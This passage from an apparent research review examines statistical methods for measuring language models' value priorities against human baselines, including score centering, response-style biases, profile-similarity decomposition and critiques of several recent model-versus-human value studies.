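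Raw scores alone can't show whether training changed a model's values, because training may also have changed how the model uses the rating scale. If training made the model rate everything half a point higher, an unchanged raw score for power would mean a real fall of half a point. To distinguish this from no change in either, a researcher needs independent evidence about how the model uses the scale.

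Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, handled the problem well in a study of people. They measured the values of 200 American adults before and after most of them talked with a chatbot about someone else's dilemma. They centered the scores but also reported the raw averages and the changes in mean rating. Their main measure was the difference between two groups of values, those that serve personal interests and those that concern relations with others. Such a difference is the same with or without centering, because the respondent's mean cancels out:

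(x₁ − x̄) − (x₂ − x̄) = x₁ − x₂

In the invented example, the gap between benevolence and power grows from 2.0 to 3.0 in both the raw and the centered scores. We can't tell from the gap alone which value's rating changed, but the gap changes only when at least one of the two ratings does.

The sum-to-zero rule also affects correlations. If ten scores always sum to zero, the variance of their sum is zero. That variance equals the ten separate variances plus the covariances of all 90 ordered pairs. If each score has the same variance σ² and the average correlation is r̄, then

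0 = 10σ² + 90r̄σ², so r̄ = −1/9 ≈ −0.11

After centering, the correlations among k scores average −1/(k − 1). Ten unrelated values would therefore have an average correlation of about −0.11, and with only four groups of values the average would be −0.33. Schwartz's theory predicts that opposing values such as benevolence and power correlate negatively, but a centered correlation of −0.11 between them would not be evidence for the theory, because centering alone could produce it.

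Centering may substantially change how values correlate with personality traits. Borg and Bardi cite a review of 60 studies on values and personality, where the correlation between power and agreeableness was −0.57 with centered scores and −0.25 with raw scores. These figures come from different studies, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

Fischer and Milfont warn against factor analysis of centered scores for the same reason. They took 150 students' answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire, centered them within each student, and checked whether the usual five factors remained. Three of the five fell short of good agreement with the raw data, scoring 0.77, 0.86 and 0.92 on an index where good agreement starts at 0.95. If a study centers a model's answers and then finds an odd structure of values, the centering may have produced that structure.

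Centered scores also cannot show which of two respondents gave a value the higher rating. Fischer and Milfont give the example of a mouse, whose tail may be longer than an elephant's relative to its body but is still shorter. Similarly, a model that rates everything low may have a higher centered power score than people do and still give power a lower rating.

### How models use rating scales

The most thorough evidence on models' answering habits comes from personality and risk questionnaires. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares 56 post-trained models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality questionnaire. About half the items measure a trait in reverse. For example, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". A respondent who agrees with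 both is probably responding to the scale rather than the content.

This makes it possible to separate the trait from the habit. If F is a respondent's average on the ordinary items, R is their average on the reversed items and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2  and  habit = (F + R)/2 − m

Among people, F and R were strongly negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82 across five traits), as they should be if answers depend on content. Among models, the correlation was positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

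These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that habit determines 80% or 90% of any one model's profile. They also provide little information about a ranking that all models share. The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, had weaker habits than the open models, but stronger ones than the average person.

Models' answering habits can also favor either "yes" or "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, turned questions with two neutral options into yes-or-no questions and put them to five models. In English, every model chose the second option more often when it was labeled "no", by 31% to 203%. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" signals agreement. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and tested only legal texts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical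 Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no".

Researchers cannot run Meyer and colleagues' test on the standard portrait questionnaires, because every portrait describes someone who holds a value, and none is reversed. But if a habit adds the same amount b to every rating, centering removes it completely. With θᵥ for the rating that the content alone would produce, and leaving out random error,

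xᵥ = θᵥ + b, so xᵥ − x̄ = θᵥ − θ̄

Centering works well against a simple habit of rating high or low, but it also removes any real difference in θ̄. It can't undo several other habits, because they don't add a constant to the ratings.

Subtracting the mean does not restore differences lost when ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose a model would rate benevolence 5.5, universalism 5.0 and power 3.5, but adds a point to each rating. Since the scale stops at 6, the ratings become 6, 6 and 4.5. Benevolence and universalism are now tied, and the gap between benevolence and power has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.5.

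Suppose another model would rate benevolence 5 and power 3, but half the time picks whichever option comes last. If the last option is 6, its average ratings are 5.5 and 4.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1. Centering corrects the overall level of the ratings but doesn't restore the gap. Song and colleagues' method of presenting the scale in both directions doesn't restore it either. Averaging the two orders gives 4.25 and 3.25, which removes the pull toward 6 but leaves a gap of 1. A model with this habit can therefore look less extreme than people even if the answers it bases on the content are more extreme.

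Centering does not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give respectable answers, because this bias raises benevolence and lowers power, which changes the shape of the profile. In the four pairs of models that Song and colleagues compared, the value behind an item explained, on average, about 42% of the variation in the base models' ratings and 61% in the post-trained models' ratings. Centered scores would show this increase whether the models' priorities had changed or they had become better at recognizing what an item measures.

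If a model refuses some items, its mean rating is calculated from the rest. If the average European in the 2012 survey had skipped the two power portraits, their mean rating would have risen from about 4.33 to 4.41, and their centered benevolence score would have fallen from 0.64 to about 0.56. A comparison of two models should therefore use means calculated from the same items.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence* describes an earlier test of nine models by Tjuatja and colleagues, in which training on human preferences made models less sensitive to wording that biases people but more sensitive to other changes. A base model and its post-trained version may therefore use the same scale differently, and part of the raw difference between them could be a difference in elevation.

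### Many runs of one model

A model can give different answers to the same question because its software usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model computes. Researchers often repeat a questionnaire many times and average the results. This reduces random error, but running one model a hundred times is closer to asking the same question a hundred times of one person who forgets each answer than to surveying a hundred people.

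When a study compares a model with people, a statistically significant difference can still be small relative to the variation among people. Suppose a model's centered benevolence score averages 0.77 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, and the European average is 0.64. The standard error of the model's average is 0.10/√100 = 0.01, so the difference of 0.13 is thirteen standard errors, which is highly significant. But the standard deviation of centered benevolence among Europeans is 0.66, so a person with the model's score would be only a fifth of a standard deviation above average, which is quite ordinary.

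More runs would make the test even more significant without making the model any more unusual. They also would not remove a stable habit, such as favoring the last option, because it persists across runs. To find such habits, researchers have to vary the questions, for example by changing the order of the options.

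## Subtracting the human average from a profile

A centered profile still contains the priorities that most people share. To find what is unusual about a respondent, a researcher also has to subtract the average profile of other respondents, called a norm or baseline. Schwartz and Bardi did this with the Singaporean teachers and the American students. Personality psychologists have studied the method in more detail, because they often ask how alike two people are, or how well a friend's description of someone matches that person's self-description.

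### Three ways for profiles to differ

The terms elevation, scatter and shape come from a 1953 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser. Budescu, in *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity*, traces a similar division to Raymond Cattell in 1949. Cronbach and Gleser's exact definition of scatter, given in the workshop slides *Person-Target Profiling* (2003), is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the profile's mean. This equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of scores.

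If S is scatter, r is the correlation between two profiles x and y, and k is the number of scores, the squared distance between the profiles splits into three terms:

Σ(xᵥ − yᵥ)² = k(x̄ − ȳ)² + (Sₓ − Sᵧ)² + 2SₓSᵧ(1 − r)

The first term comes from elevation and the second from scatter. The third is zero when the shapes are identical. Distance depends on elevation, scatter and shape, but correlation depends only on shape. One study can therefore correctly report that a model correlates highly with people while another correctly reports that the same model is far from them.

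Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, tried 88 measures of profile similarity on five sets of emotion ratings. The 43 they kept fell into three groups: measures based on differences between paired scores, measures based on products, and a mixed group. The Pearson correlation behaved like different kinds of measure in different data sets, so they recommend alternatives such as the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks.

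Ranks are less suitable for values. The human averages for self-direction, universalism and security are so close that a trivial change can reorder them, while the wide gap above power counts as a single step like any other. A rank correlation is still a useful check. Carlier and colleagues suggest that researchers who are unsure calculate two very different measures and see whether the conclusion holds for both.

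### Alike, or merely normal

Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, illustrate the subtraction with an invented man called Tim. On scales from 0 to 9, Tim scores 5 for lazy, 7 for self-assured and 7 for friendly. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Tim scores higher for friendly than for lazy, but so does nearly everyone. Subtracting the average from his scores gives +2, +1 and −1, so he is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than average.

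*A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) calls the average person's profile *normative* and the profile of a person's differences from it *distinctive*. Any two people's raw profiles tend to resemble each other because both resemble the normative one. A high correlation between a husband's and wife's profiles may therefore mean only that both people are fairly typical.

The average profile is also flattering, since people mostly attribute good qualities to themselves and to those they know. In 2016 Dustin Wood and Michael Furr showed that this can distort research on couples. People in happy relationships may describe themselves favorably, and favorable self-descriptions resemble each other, so similarity will correlate with happiness even if no couple is especially well matched. They found this problem, which they call the normative desirability confound, with a variety of questionnaires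 and similarity measures.

According to Borkenau and Leising, people with higher self-esteem describe themselves more normatively, and people who like someone describe that person more normatively. Descriptions of disliked people are more neutral and resemble each other less. One proposed explanation is that profiles become more alike as they approach the ideal, because there are fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short of it. If so, chatbots from competing companies could end up with similar value profiles simply because each company aimed for a respectable assistant.

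Normal and desirable are not quite the same, however. Borkenau and Leising cite evidence that part of normativeness is independent of desirability. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood* points out that someone can describe a stranger normatively either by knowing what the average person is like or by assuming the best. The same ambiguity applies to a language model that reproduces the human ranking.

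Researchers now often remove the norm. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted the average score for each way of handling emotions before correlating the partners' profiles. It used separate averages for men and women because their norms can differ.

### Separating the consensus from the rest

Subtracting the average removes the norm completely only if the respondent's profile contains exactly one copy of it. Tim's contains less than one, so his distinctive profile is nearly the norm upside down, correlating about −0.95 with the normative one. This happens only because his three scores are closer together than most people's.

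A regression allows for this. Let m be a model's centered profile and c the centered human baseline, so that the ten scores in each sum to zero. Then write

mᵥ = b·cᵥ + dᵥ

where b is the same for every value. The consensus component is b·c, and the distinctive component is d. To make the consensus component account for as much of the profile as possible, choose the b that minimizes Σ(mᵥ − b·cᵥ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

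Σcᵥ(mᵥ − b·cᵥ) = 0, so b = Σmᵥcᵥ / Σcᵥ²

The equation on the left also means that Σcᵥdᵥ = 0. Since c and d both sum to zero, they are uncorrelated. The cross term therefore vanishes when we square the profile and add up:

Σmᵥ² = b²Σcᵥ² + Σdᵥ²

Dividing the consensus part by the total gives

b²Σcᵥ² / Σmᵥ² = (Σmᵥcᵥ)² / (Σmᵥ² × Σcᵥ²) = r²

The squared correlation is thus the share of the profile's variation that a multiple of the human baseline can account for. With r = 0.91, that share is 83%, and the distinctive component accounts for the other 17%.

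The slope b measures how wide the model's gaps between values are compared with the human average, apart from the model's distinctive component. If b is 1, the gaps are the usual human size. If b is above 1, they are wider, and if b is between 0 and 1, they are narrower but the human ranking is the same. The slopes of the nations that make up a baseline always average exactly 1.

The table applies this to the adult averages from 13 nations, centered on their mean of 3.80. Both models are invented, and neither has a distinctive component.

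| Value | Human baseline | Model with b = 1.5 | Its difference from people | Difference for a model with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.92 | +1.38 | +0.46 | −0.46 |
| Self-direction | +0.62 | +0.93 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Universalism | +0.62 | +0.93 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| Security | +0.58 | +0.87 | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Conformity | +0.39 | +0.59 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Achievement | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
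| Hedonism | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Stimulation | −0.72 | −1.08 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| Tradition | −0.95 | −1.42 | −0.47 | +0.47 |
| Power | −1.45 | −2.17 | −0.72 | +0.72 |

On plain subtraction, the model with b = 1.5 looks unusually kind and unusually averse to power. In fact it has the human ranking with every gap half as wide again. The general rule is

mᵥ − cᵥ = (b − 1)cᵥ + dᵥ

so plain subtraction mixes exaggeration with the distinctive component. The two can be of similar size. The exaggerating model is at a distance of 1.19 from the human baseline, entirely because of scatter. The centered profile of the American students is only 1.03 from that of students worldwide, but nearly all of that distance comes from shape.

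The model with b = 0.5 shows a more serious problem with plain subtraction. A model that follows the human ranking half the time and answers at random the other half would have this profile. Subtraction would make it seem to value power unusually highly and kindness unusually little, although its only peculiarity is the random answers.

### When the regression misleads

The regression can also hide a real difference. Squaring the centered scores in the table shows that power alone supplies 37% of the variation in the human baseline, so the slope depends heavily on how a model rates power. Suppose a model matches people on everything except power, which it rates a full point higher. Its centered power score is then 0.90 above the human one. But the higher score also flattens the profile and lowers the slope to 0.74, and the lower slope accounts for part of the difference in power. The distinctive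 component therefore shows only +0.53 for power, and it shows +0.14 for benevolence, although the model rates benevolence exactly as people do.

The American students may be a real case of this. Schwartz and Bardi report that these students rate power 0.28 higher than students worldwide do. Regressing the Americans' published scores on the student baseline gives a slope of 0.85. Of the 0.28, about 0.12 then comes from a higher mean over the ten values and about 0.20 from smaller gaps between the values, which leaves −0.05 in the distinctive component. The Americans' low universalism (−0.53) and high hedonism (+0.58) remain after the regression, but their higher rating of power does not.

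The Americans may still have an unusual interest in power, because their higher rating of power is one reason the slope is below 1. A slope is convincing evidence of exaggeration or flattening only if most of the values fit that pattern, as all ten in the table do. A researcher can check this by recalculating the slope without power and seeing whether it stays about the same.

Borkenau and Leising recommend analyzing the raw, normative and distinctive profiles together, and the same advice applies to language models. If a study reports the plain differences, the slope and the distinctive component, readers can see whether a surprising score depends on the method.

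In *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads*, Brandstätter, Brandstätter and Pelka (2018) prefer to use two measures together rather than subtract a norm. In five studies, they predicted satisfaction from how far apart the partners' self-ratings were and how often each person chose an extremely favorable rating. Each measure was a stronger predictor when both were included than it was alone.

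A similar approach could help separate the human average from social desirability in a model's answers. A researcher could ask people to rate how good each answer would make someone look, then predict the model's profile from both the human baseline and these ratings. But ten scores are too few. If the two predictors correlate at 0.9, the variance of each estimated effect is more than five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The method would work better on the 40 separate portraits, and best on portraits where the typical answer and the flattering answer differ.

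### How large is a large difference?

A difference of 0.46 on benevolence means little until we know how much people vary. Dividing it by a standard deviation gives a z-score, but the result depends on which group's standard deviation we use. The averages of the 13 nations have a standard deviation of 0.27 for benevolence, so the exaggerating model is 1.7 standard deviations above the human average, which would be unusual for a country.

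The model might still score like an ordinary person, because individuals vary far more than national averages do. Schwartz and Bardi do not report the standard deviation between individuals, but if it were 1.0, the model would be less than half a standard deviation above the average person. Researchers should state whether they are comparing the model with individuals or with national averages, and preferably report both.

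With only 13 nations, the standard deviation between them is uncertain. For universalism, it is 0.18 among the adult samples but 0.31 among the teachers. The exaggerating model's difference of 0.31 is therefore 1.7 standard deviations using the adult samples and 1.0 using the teachers.

Another way to judge how similar two profiles are is to compare them with random pairs. *An exploratory study of perceived and actual similarity in extraversion* compared 30 pairs of female Japanese students who were friends with 30 random pairs. The friends differed in extraversion by 0.18 on average, as did the random pairs. In their moral attitudes toward bad manners, the friends differed by 0.13 and the random pairs by 0.22. Only the comparison with random pairs shows that the friends were more alike than would be expected by chance in these attitudes, but not in extraversion.

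*A comparison of mean partialing and dual-hypothesis testing to evaluate stereotype effects* (2006) compares such a chance baseline with subtracting the average profile. It recommends testing an observed similarity twice, once against zero and once against the similarity expected by chance. In two samples, this produced fewer false findings of similarity than subtraction did, although the methods agreed when the shared pattern was strongest.

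The correlation expected by chance is high for values. If two nations each correlate 0.92 with the human baseline, and their departures from it are unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85. A model that correlates 0.85 with Japan therefore shows no special affinity with Japan. It would have to correlate more highly with Japan than with other countries.

Testing whether a model's correlation with the human average differs from zero sets the bar too low. With ten values, any correlation above about 0.63 is significant at the usual 5% level. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would pass, even though students in 51 of the 54 nations agree with the average more closely. A better test is to compare the model with the range of human samples, 83% of which correlate at least 0.80 with the average. By that standard, a model with a correlation of 0.91 resembles a typical nation.

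A typical person's value profile departs further from the human average than the model's does. If a person's departures vary as much across values as the average profile itself does, that person's correlation with the average would be about 1/√2, or 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.91 would then be closer to the average than most people are.

### How much ten scores can tell us

A correlation over ten values is imprecise. The usual way to estimate its uncertainty, Fisher's transformation, converts r to

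z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs of scores. For r = 0.91 and n = 10, z is 1.53 and its standard error is 0.38. Converting the 95% interval back gives correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. The consensus share could then be anything from 43% to 96%.

This interval is only a rough guide. The formula treats the ten values as independent draws from a larger population, but Schwartz meant them to be nearly the whole set, and neighbors on his circle tend to be correlated. Carlier and colleagues raise the same problem for emotions and leave the reliability of short profiles to future research. A more direct method is to recalculate the correlation many times with different items, prompts and runs, and report how much it varies. If two models have correlations of 0.88 and 0.93, and each figure changes by 0.05 when the researcher drops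 a few items, there is no reason to call either model more human.

Even a precise correlation can overstate agreement. Suppose a model gives power, tradition and stimulation the same low rating and the other seven values the same high one. Its ratings don't distinguish benevolence from hedonism, or power from stimulation, yet their correlation with the adult averages is 0.91. A model that rates power lower and the other nine values equally reaches 0.64, which is enough to pass the test against zero.

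The individual scores therefore need checking even when the correlation is high. In the two-level model, the consensus share is 82%, but the distinctive component would still show hedonism well above the human level and benevolence below it.

### Choosing whom to compare with

Computing a human average requires choosing how to weight different groups. Schwartz and Bardi weighted nations equally, and weighting world regions equally instead made almost no difference. They note that one could also weight by population, but they did not report an average computed that way.

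Witte (2020) argues in *Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* that an average over individuals cannot measure the values of a culture as such. This objection matters for claims about what "humanity" or "Japan" values. It matters less for a baseline, which serves as a reference point even if nobody holds exactly those values.

A single country makes sense as a baseline when the question is about that country, for example whether a tutoring program's priorities match those of the families who use it. It is a poor substitute for the worldwide average. Suppose a model had exactly the average profile of students worldwide, and a researcher centered it on the average for American students. The model would seem unusually concerned with strangers and nature (+0.60 on universalism), indifferent to pleasure (−0.58 on hedonism) and unambitious (−0.40 on achievement), but only because American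 students differ from the worldwide average on those values.

A language model learns mainly from people who write online text, but nobody can draw a random sample of them to use as a baseline. A researcher could reweight an existing survey toward the groups that write the most, by country, age and level of education, but would have to guess which groups those are. Even a perfect survey would contain only self-reports. Testing a base model is a more direct way to find out what it learned from the text.

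People asked to make a good impression would be a useful second baseline, because instructions affect how normative a description is. In an experiment that Borkenau and Leising describe, observers watched videos of strangers, and those told to form the most accurate impression possible gave descriptions that were less normative and closer to the strangers' distinctive self-descriptions than the other observers' were. If a model's profile were closer to that of people trying to impress than to that of people answering normally, social desirability would be a plausible explanation, but a model with genuinely admirable priorities would give similar answers.

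Norms also vary with social roles. *Injunctive Norm Profiles Across Roles* uses the distinction between normative and distinctive profiles to compare what people in China and the United States consider proper behavior in different roles. An assistant's role calls for helpfulness but not ambition, so a chatbot might look distinctive compared with the general public but ordinary compared with nurses or librarians describing how they should act at work.

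Subtracting the average of other models from a model's profile removes whatever the models share, so other models are the right baseline only for asking how one company's model differs from its competitors.

### Keeping to one questionnaire

The model and the people in the baseline have to answer the same questions on the same scale. On the nine-point Schwartz Value Survey, the adults in the 13 nations rated benevolence 2.37 points above power. On the 21-item portrait questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale, the gap for Europeans was 1.44. If a model gave exactly the average European answers to the portraits, a researcher who compared them with the Schwartz Value Survey averages would find a gap only 61% as large as expected, and could wrongly conclude that the model separates the two values less than people do.

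Rescaling the scores doesn't fully solve this. The longest portrait questionnaire also has a six-point scale, but its gap between caring for close others and power over people was 2.19 in the median group. The questionnaires differ in their portraits and samples as well as their scales. Dividing each profile by its own scatter makes shapes easier to compare across questionnaires, but it hides exaggeration.

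Response coding can cause a simpler error. The European Social Survey records "very much like me" as 1 and "not like me at all" as 6. If a researcher forgets to reverse these numbers, a model whose profile perfectly matches the human average will appear to have a correlation of −1 with people.

### Distinctive does not mean trained in

Subtracting a human baseline shows whether a model differs from people, but not whether post-training produced its values. The decomposition makes the reason exact. A post-trained model's profile is its base model's profile plus the post-training shift. If we split all three using the same human baseline, the slopes add up, and so do the distinctive components:

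b(finished) = b(base) + b(shift)

d(finished) = d(base) + d(shift)

A survey of the finished model gives only the left-hand sides. Infinitely many combinations of base model and shift would fit them. The table shows three invented ones, with universalism as the only value that may depart from the human pattern. (To keep the table short, it leaves out the small offsetting changes in other values.)

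| What happened | Base model | Post-training shift | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training taught the human ranking | b = 0.1, nothing distinctive | b = 0.9, nothing distinctive | b = 1.0, nothing distinctive |
| The web text was already unusual | b = 1.0, universalism +0.5 | None | b = 1.0, universalism +0.5 |
| Training removed an oddity | b = 1.0, universalism +0.5 | Universalism −0.5 | b = 1.0, nothing distinctive |

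In the top row, post-training produced nine tenths of the gaps between values, but subtracting the human baseline leaves nothing because post-training instilled exactly what people already favor. The subtraction also hides the change in the bottom row, and in the middle row it leaves a difference that post-training did not cause.

Subtracting the average can also hide what people were taught. The Singaporean teachers' benevolence score was exactly average, but they may still have been taught to be kind. If families everywhere teach benevolence, as Schwartz and Bardi think, subtracting the worldwide average removes the effect of that teaching and leaves only the effect of what Singapore teaches differently.

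Ranking benevolence first doesn't show that a model learned benevolence in post-training, because people typically rank it first too. But this match with the human average isn't evidence that pretraining produced the ranking, so human consensus shouldn't get the credit by default just because the profile is ordinary.

A distinctive component can give a clue about its origin when it is specific. Suppose a company wrote, before training, that its assistant should value independent thinking far more than tradition, and the finished model differed from people in exactly that way while other companies' models did not. Post-training would be the most likely explanation. But the company might also have chosen different pretraining text, and only its base model could show whether the difference was already there before post-training.

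## Surveys of finished models set beside human answers

Most studies of models' values survey only finished models and compare their answers with people's. Two recent studies seem to contradict each other. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that models "match human decision patterns with remarkable fidelity". Zhang and colleagues write that models converge on "a highly concentrated, idealized value core", which they place outside the range of human groups. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team asked and how it scored the answers.

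### Ten models and 47 Americans

Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed at least three of five attention checks. They also tested ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The people and the models answered the same 40-item portrait questionnaire, and the researchers centered each respondent's scores.

The models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence near the top and power, achievement and tradition near the bottom. Their average profile correlated 0.91 with that of the 47 people. The language of the questionnaire made little difference, since each model's profile from a Chinese translation correlated at least 0.95 with its English one. But a correlation over ten values is imprecise, and the 47 people were not fully representative of humanity, since their average profile correlated only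 0.79 with Schwartz and Cieciuch's international results.

To find out which values guide practical choices, the researchers also collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships or ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers sorted the 20 actions into five multiple-choice questions, each with four options representing different values. A respondent's score for a value is the percentage of their choices that represented it, minus the 10% expected by chance.

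On these questions, the average model's answers correlated 0.99 with the average person's, and every pair of models correlated at least 0.99. But neither group's choices matched its questionnaire answers well. The correlation between choices and questionnaire answers was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch a "knowledge-action gap".

### How far the options decide the choice

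The published example suggests a simpler explanation for both results. A separated parent learns that the father of their three-year-old plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without first having the discussion the parents had agreed on. The parent can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to go over the agreement, think about how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Most advisers would probably recommend the meeting, whatever their values, because it deals with the problem.

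If the options for power often sound bossy and the options for tradition often miss the point, people and models will both avoid them. This would explain why the study found that people and models agree closely with each other, but that their choices have little to do with how they rate power and tradition on a questionnaire.

The researchers' checks don't rule this out. Two experts who looked for the action that matched a given value found it 91.3% of the time, and four of the models found it 88.7% of the time. So the options express their values, but they may still differ in how sensible they are. The researchers also found that models did not favor the actions written by either GPT-4o or Qwen-2.5, but that check didn't measure whether the power options were as good as the others. To test the explanation, they could ask people to rate each option as advice and see whether the ratings predict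 the choices.

The gap between stated and enacted values is weak evidence for other reasons. With ten values, correlations of 0.32 and 0.41 do not differ reliably from each other or from zero. They also compare group averages, so they can't show whether people who rate power higher choose the power option more often, which is what acting on one's values usually means. Finally, picking an option in a quiz is closer to giving advice than to acting.

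Huang and colleagues contrast the near-identical models with the people, whose correlations with one another ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of this contrast is measurement error. Each person answered about 107 questions, while nearly all the models answered 15,000, in five wordings. Each value was an option in about 43 of a person's questions, so luck alone would move its share of that person's choices by about

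√(43 × ¼ × ¾) / 107 ≈ 0.0265

or 2.65 percentage points. Suppose two people had exactly the same priorities, and the true shares for the ten values had a standard deviation of 5 points. Their measured profiles would then correlate only about 5²/(5² + 2.65²) ≈ 0.78. Two models with the same priorities would correlate almost perfectly. People surely do differ more than these models, but the raw correlations overstate by how much.

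### What people and models want from an AI

Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, compared many more models with people, but asked which qualities matter for an AI to work well, not about Schwartz's values. They drew the qualities from 11 models' answers to open questions, which they grouped into six themes. Then 75 models and 376 American adults rated two statements for each theme from 0 to 10. The table gives the average ratings, and the same ratings centered on each group's mean.

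| Theme | Models | People | Models, centered | People, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Relational integration (earning users' trust) | 8.83 | 6.88 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Agency (setting its own goals) | 1.79 | 3.55 | −6.3 | −2.9 |

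Lau and colleagues conclude that most models rank values in the same order as humans do, and that some exaggerate the differences between values. The averages seem to support this. The models' profile correlates with the human one at 0.98, and regressing the models' profile on the human one gives a slope of 2.1, so the differences between values are about twice as large for the models.

However, nearly all of the agreement concerns agency. People and models both answer that an AI should not choose its own goals, and models reject the idea more strongly. Without agency, the correlation between the two columns of averages falls to 0.04. Of the remaining five qualities, people rate adaptive capacity highest, while models rate ethics highest and adaptive capacity fourth. The slope of 2.1 also depends on agency, so it isn't evidence that models exaggerate human ratings in general.

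To score each model, the researchers multiplied its correlation with the average human profile by 1/(1 + d), where d is the typical difference between the two centered profiles. A high score therefore requires both a similar pattern across themes and gaps of similar size between them. In the lowest-scoring quarter of models, the correlation averaged 0.93, but the other five themes were 8.94 points above agency on average. This gap was 5.53 points in the highest-scoring quarter and 3.50 among people, so even the models that resemble people most tend to reject agency more strongly than the average person does.

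Newer and more powerful models were not closer to people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored highest (0.575), and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was among the lowest (0.303). Models with names like "mini" or "Flash", which suggest speed and low cost, averaged 0.411, compared with 0.299 for those labeled as reasoning models.

The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference over agency. Models were instructed to answer "as an AI model" and people "as an AI user", so a person rating the statement is thinking about a product, while a model is answering about itself. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking models to answer as users.

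### World Values Survey scores

Zhang and colleagues had the largest human sample, about 95,000 people, but the World Values Survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's ten values. They therefore had five language models decide by majority vote which values each of 242 items reflects. Some of the results are odd. For example, all five models assigned an item on the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although friendship seems to belong with benevolence.

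The resulting human ranking is also odd. The average person's top three values are universalism, power and conformity, whereas power ranks last in almost every group on Schwartz's questionnaires, so "power" here is probably not what Schwartz measures. Models' rankings also change with the instrument. GPT-4o's top three values in this study are stimulation, universalism and achievement, but achievement ranks near the bottom for the models, including GPT-4o, on Huang and colleagues' questionnaire.

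The scoring puts each answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the answers for each value. Zhang and colleagues describe no centering, so a difference in overall score level adds to the distances. The two most distant countries are 0.484 apart, and a model could be that far from a country with identical priorities just by scoring 0.153 higher on every value. On an item with five possible answers, adjacent answers are 0.25 apart, so 0.153 is about 0.6 of a step.

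Elevation is unlikely to explain the whole distance, though. In the study's table of representative models, the closed models are 0.984 from the human average. Elevation alone would produce that distance only if they scored 0.31 higher on every value, which is more than a full step.

The researchers split the squared distance between models and countries into two parts. They attribute 91.9% of it to differences between the average profiles, and the rest to how answers vary around those averages. But the first part combines differences in elevation, scatter and shape, so the split does not show whether models have unusual priorities.

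Models and people also answered under different conditions. The people took an ordinary survey, while the models answered each item in 625 invented situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and social hierarchy. The researchers found that such situations change the scores, especially for power, stimulation and hedonism.

The claim that the core is narrow rests on a further finding that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the least varied country. But repeated answers from one model are not comparable to single answers from many people. Comparing different models is closer to comparing different people, and the models are less uniform by that comparison, with distances from the human average ranging from 0.410 to 1.505.

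### Values in replies, morals and reasons

Three other studies used material closer to ordinary conversation. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) created the replies that Song and colleagues later used to check questionnaire results. To find which replies appeal to people with particular values, they had raters fill in the 21-item portrait questionnaire and say how similar various replies were to their own thoughts. A reply became a test item for security, for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters cared about security. The researchers then had 44 models rate the replies, and centered the scores.

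Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. This is close to the human consensus, except that people rank achievement in the middle.

Even that difference may not be real, because people who value achievement may like a reply more than others do while most people still dislike it. A model that shares the general dislike would get a low achievement score without being unusual. About 46 people rated each reply, so Han and colleagues could check this by subtracting each reply's average human rating from the model's rating.

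In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the morals of stories. They translated summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and collected three morals written by people for each novel in each language, 588 in all. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392 in the role of native speakers from the relevant countries. The same two models then labeled all the morals with Schwartz's values.

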